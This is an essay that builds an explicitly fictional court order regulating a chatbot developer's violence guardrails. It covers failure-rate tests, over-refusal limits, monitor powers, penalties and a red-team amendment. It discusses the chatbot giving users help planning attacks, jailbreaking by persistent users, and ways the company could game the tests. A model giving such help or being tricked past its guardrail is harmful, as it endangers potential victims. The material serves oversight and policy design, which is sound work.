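The order below is a made-up example, set in a fictional case, that shows how the parties could write a guardrail order that a judge can check. A state attorney general sues Norvane, a developer whose chatbot gave several users detailed help with planning serious violence. Norvane denies liability but agrees to an interim order while the case is pending.

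Real lawsuits contain similar allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its existing protections. Norvane's case is also in a state court. A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

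Several terms are adapted from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued against Meta on 6 August. After a trial, he ordered Meta to protect children on Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico for five years, and to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm. His order is final rather than interim, and Meta has said it will appeal. But the order contains deadlines and a numerical target, which the lyrics stipulation lacks.

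### What the order forbids, and where

> Clause 1. A forbidden output is an answer that gives specific, usable help with killing or seriously injuring people, when the conversation shows that the user has that purpose. Two graders judge answers against a sealed set of examples, and a third decides any answer they disagree about or Norvane challenges.

The condition about purpose protects novelists, historians and people frightened by a threat. A ban on the whole subject would be easier to grade but would turn them all away. The examples matter because a judge may refuse a request that is too broad. Judge Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's demands about Meta's recommendation algorithm as "vague and aspirational". His own rule about chatbots isn't much more precise, since it tells Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors without defining "romantic" or giving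 a failure rate. When Meta expressed surprise that people misused its chatbots, an excuse Norvane might also try, he answered that any company should expect misuse.

> Clause 2. The order covers every product through which customers use Norvane's models, every later version, and any company that buys the business.

The order could instead protect only people in the state that sued, as Biedscheid's does. Meta had told him it would need to build special apps for New Mexico and might have to leave the state, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta threatens leaving new mexico*. Norvane runs the same model everywhere and would save little by keeping a weaker guardrail for other states, so it has reason to accept an order that covers the model in every state. A judge would find that broader coverage harder to justify if Norvane objected.

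### The tests and their limits

> Clause 3. Within 30 days, the monitor tests the current version and lodges the results and a description of the guardrail with the court under seal. Norvane keeps a working copy of that version.

Meta also had 30 days to report its baseline, the rate at which it detects new images of child sexual abuse. It must improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of the five years. The decree doesn't specify whether this means 5% of the old rate or five percentage points, so a company that started at 60% might need to reach 63% or 65%. Worse, nobody can calculate a detection rate from live traffic without knowing how many images the system missed. Meta raised this objection when the state wanted 99% detection, writing that it "would never be able to prove" that it had complied. Norvane's monitor avoids the problem by writing the test requests, so it knows how many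 there are.

> Clause 4. The monitor sends the version 3,000 requests that show a violent purpose, worded as ordinary users would word them. The version passes if the results show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.5%.

A version passes with at most eight failures in 3,000, a measured rate of 0.27%. The measured rate could be below the true rate by chance, and the clause makes Norvane bear that risk. For a 96% chance of passing, a version needs a true failure rate of about 0.15%.

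The draft order allows Norvane to release a version only if it has 8 or fewer failures, and penalizes the company only if a version has 23 or more. If the state had to prove that the rate was above 0.5% to block a release, it would need 23 failures, and Norvane could sell a version with between 9 and 22 even though nobody would know whether it met the limit.

The parties would have to negotiate the 0.5% limit, because no formula produces it. If the chatbot received 20,000 such requests a month, a guardrail exactly at the limit would let through 100 forbidden outputs.

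> Clause 5. The version may refuse no more than 3% of 2,000 lawful requests on related subjects, such as crime fiction, military history and self-defence.

Without this clause, Norvane could pass the first test by refusing to discuss violence at all. The order doesn't leave this problem to the market because Norvane might accept losing a few customers, such as crime writers, to avoid a penalty. The limit applies to the measured rate, with no margin for sampling error, because a few extra refusals do much less harm than a few extra forbidden outputs.

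> Clause 6. Norvane must pass both tests again, with new requests, before it releases a new version or loosens the guardrail. The monitor has ten working days to finish.

Norvane may tighten the guardrail without waiting. Biedscheid chose a simpler rule, under which Meta cannot remove or reduce its minimum protections unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. That rule needs no testers, but the two sides can still argue over whether a change reduces those protections. Testing takes more work. Having two graders spend two minutes each on every one of the 5,000 answers would take 333 hours, so the monitor would have to employ five full-time graders to meet the deadline.

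### Reports, access and notices

> Clause 7. A person at Norvane reviews every user's report of a forbidden output within 48 hours. Norvane sends confirmed cases to the monitor and the state within three days, leaving out the user's name unless someone appears to be in danger.

Meta has the same 48 hours to review reports of child sexual exploitation. Its general compliance reports are due only on 30 June and 31 December, which is frequent enough to measure progress but too infrequent to help when a user may be about to attack someone. Even the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for most incidents would be too long in that situation. Chapman and colleagues also want companies to tell the person who reported a problem what happened next, which Norvane could easily do.

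> Clause 8. Both sides choose the monitor, and Norvane pays for the monitoring. The monitor may test every covered version, read incident records and interview safety staff, but only to check compliance with this order.

New Mexico wanted a much more powerful monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitor would have investigated Meta's internal systems, received confidential reports from employees and published its findings for at least five years. *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports a Meta compliance executive's testimony that a monitor would only slow down new safety features.

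Biedscheid also had another reason for refusing the request. He compared Meta to a factory, where a monitor normally measures known pollutants against set levels. New Mexico's monitor would have chosen both what to measure and what levels to allow. He said he might still appoint one later if the parties kept fighting over a particular term. Norvane's monitor has fixed limits to apply and a deadline to meet, which addresses the judge's objection and some of the executive's. But the monitor therefore cannot pursue a danger that nobody thought to list.

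> Clause 9. The state may notify Norvane of any forbidden output by sending the full conversation. Norvane has 14 days to fix the fault or explain in writing why it will not.

Meta has 45 days to answer in a comparable procedure about the format of its reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation cases. A fault that could help someone commit murder needs a quicker answer. A notice does not trigger a penalty by itself, because even a guardrail that passes its tests will sometimes fail. The order could treat each unfixed example as a breach, but that would give Norvane a reason to block only the exact wording in the notice and leave the underlying weakness unfixed.

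### Penalties, suspension and expiry

> Clause 10. Norvane pays $50,000 for each day that a report or answer is late. It pays $250,000 a day, doubling every week, while it sells a version that has not passed its tests or that fails 23 or more times in a later test.

If Norvane sold an untested version for three weeks, it would owe $12.25 million. Many laws set penalties per violation instead. The New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each to reach its $375 million verdict, and Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land (2026). At Florida's maximum rate, 100 forbidden outputs would cost Norvane $1 million. But paying for every failure it discovered would give Norvane a strong reason to stop looking. Clause 10 therefore mostly penalizes lapses that Norvane can avoid by doing the work the order requires.

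> Clause 11. If Norvane learns of a reliable way to get forbidden outputs and does not block it within 24 hours, the judge may suspend the affected feature for up to 14 days. The suspension then ends unless the judge extends it after a hearing.

The account lock in Jane Doe's case also ran to a fixed date. Letting the monitor suspend the feature would be faster, especially on a weekend, but it would give a private expert a power that belongs to the judge.

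> Clause 12. The order ends after 18 months or at final judgment, whichever comes first, unless the judge renews it. The judge reviews the limits every six months.

A five-year term like Meta's would be too long for a company that has not lost a trial. Biedscheid also paused Meta's term during any appeal, provided Meta posts a bond. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, point out that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new features. Without one, an 18-month order could expire before a company did anything, so Norvane's first test must take place within 30 days. The order has a fixed term rather than lasting until the case ends because the lyrics case has already lasted three years, and nobody can choose a sensible failure rate that far ahead.

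### A new version fails its test

Version 3 of Norvane's model passes the baseline test with six failures. Five months later Norvane submits version 4, and the graders find 18 failures, a rate of 0.6%.

Norvane challenges 11 of them. The monitor mixes those 11 answers with 40 that both graders passed, so the third grader cannot tell which ones Norvane wants changed. The third grader clears six of the 11 and finds no new failures. That leaves 12 failures, and the monitor reports to the judge that version 4 has failed.

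Norvane objects that 12 failures in 3,000 is 0.4%, which is below the limit. The objection fails under Clause 4, which requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. At that confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 0.65%.

The remaining dispute is about the definition in clause 1, so the judge decides it. In three of the disputed answers, the chatbot began by refusing but then gave the help. Norvane calls these refusals, but the judge disagrees because the clause covers any answer that gives the help. The judge removes the other two from the count because nothing in the conversation showed the user's violent purpose until after the chatbot had answered.

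| Stage | Failures in 3,000 | Measured rate | Highest rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graders | 18 | 0.60% | 0.89% |
| Third grader | 12 | 0.40% | 0.65% |
| Judge's ruling | 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

Version 4 has still failed, and clause 6 keeps it off the market. The state asks for a penalty, but the judge refuses because clause 10 applies only to versions Norvane sells, and customers are still using version 3.

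After Norvane repairs the guardrail, the chatbot has only two failures in the next test, but it refuses 96 of the 2,000 lawful requests, or 4.8%, which breaks clause 5. After a second repair, it has five failures and 46 refusals, and Norvane releases the model 11 weeks after first submitting it. The dispute over grading took three of those weeks, which Norvane could have saved by starting the first repair during it.

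### How Norvane could obey the order while the danger grows

Clause 4 counts every failure equally. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 requests concern attacks on large numbers of people, and all eight permitted failures fall among them. The guardrail would then fail on 2.7% of the most dangerous requests and still pass. A more capable model could also give attackers better help each time it failed, without failing more often. If Norvane doubled its users, the number of forbidden outputs could double while the failure rate stayed the same.

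Norvane could also keep submitting versions until one passed by luck. A version that truly fails 0.5% of the time has less than a 4% chance of passing. If Norvane submitted ten slightly different versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 32%.

The definition also has a gap. If a user describes a planned attack on Monday and asks for help in a new conversation on Tuesday, the answer may not count as forbidden. Norvane could make this more common by switching off the chatbot's memory between conversations, and could present the change as a privacy improvement.

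The most serious weakness is that clause 4 tests only ordinary wording, so the monitor might not notice if version 4 were much easier for a persistent user to trick than version 3.

### How the state could abuse the notices

A guardrail with a failure rate of 0.15% would almost always pass, but an investigator who sent it 2,000 requests a week would find about three failures a week. The state could send a notice about each failure, roughly 156 a year, and Norvane's engineers would have to answer each one within 14 days. An attorney general running for re-election could announce every notice to the press. The state could also save up its examples and send them just before a launch.

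The judge could reduce the burden by making the state combine its notices into one each month, except when a failure puts someone in immediate danger. Publicity is harder to control, because the public has a legitimate interest in knowing that a chatbot helps people plan attacks.

### What the order would miss

The order covers products that customers use, but not models that Norvane is still training or testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while it experiments with its models, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. Norvane could pass every test in the order and still have a similar accident.

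The order also binds only Norvane, so a user its chatbot refuses can try a competitor's. Biedscheid rejected strict age checks partly because he thought they would push children towards platforms outside the case.

A refusal also does not protect the person the user wants to hurt. Clause 7 requires a report when the chatbot has given forbidden help, but not when it has correctly refused someone who named a victim. A duty to warn would fill that gap, but Norvane would then have to judge which users were serious and pass their private conversations to the police.

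### The amended clause

The draft most needs protection against persistent users who want to kill many people, so the amendment goes into the release test.

> Clause 6, as amended. Norvane must pass both tests again, with new requests, before it releases a new version or loosens the guardrail. Five outside experts who know how the guardrail works also spend two weeks trying to get help with killing large numbers of people, and Norvane must block every method that succeeds more than once in 100 attempts.

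The experts repeat each promising method 100 times and count it as a real weakness only if it works at least twice, since a single success could be luck. This rule catches a method that works one time in 20 about 96% of the time. If the guardrail fails at random on one dangerous request in 1,000, a useless method will be counted as a weakness less than 1% of the time.

The monitor could instead add several thousand ordinary requests about large attacks and allow a lower failure rate for them. That would fix the problem of averages but not that of persistent users. The amendment also makes it harder to submit ten versions in the hope that one passes, because each would need its own two weeks of expert work.

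Norvane would object to the delay, with some justification. The experts can work at the same time as the graders, but each new method they find requires another repair. The experts would also produce a collection of dangerous answers, which the monitor would have to keep sealed and eventually destroy. If they find nothing, the judge learns that five skilled people failed for two weeks, which is useful but does not rule out that a sixth could succeed.
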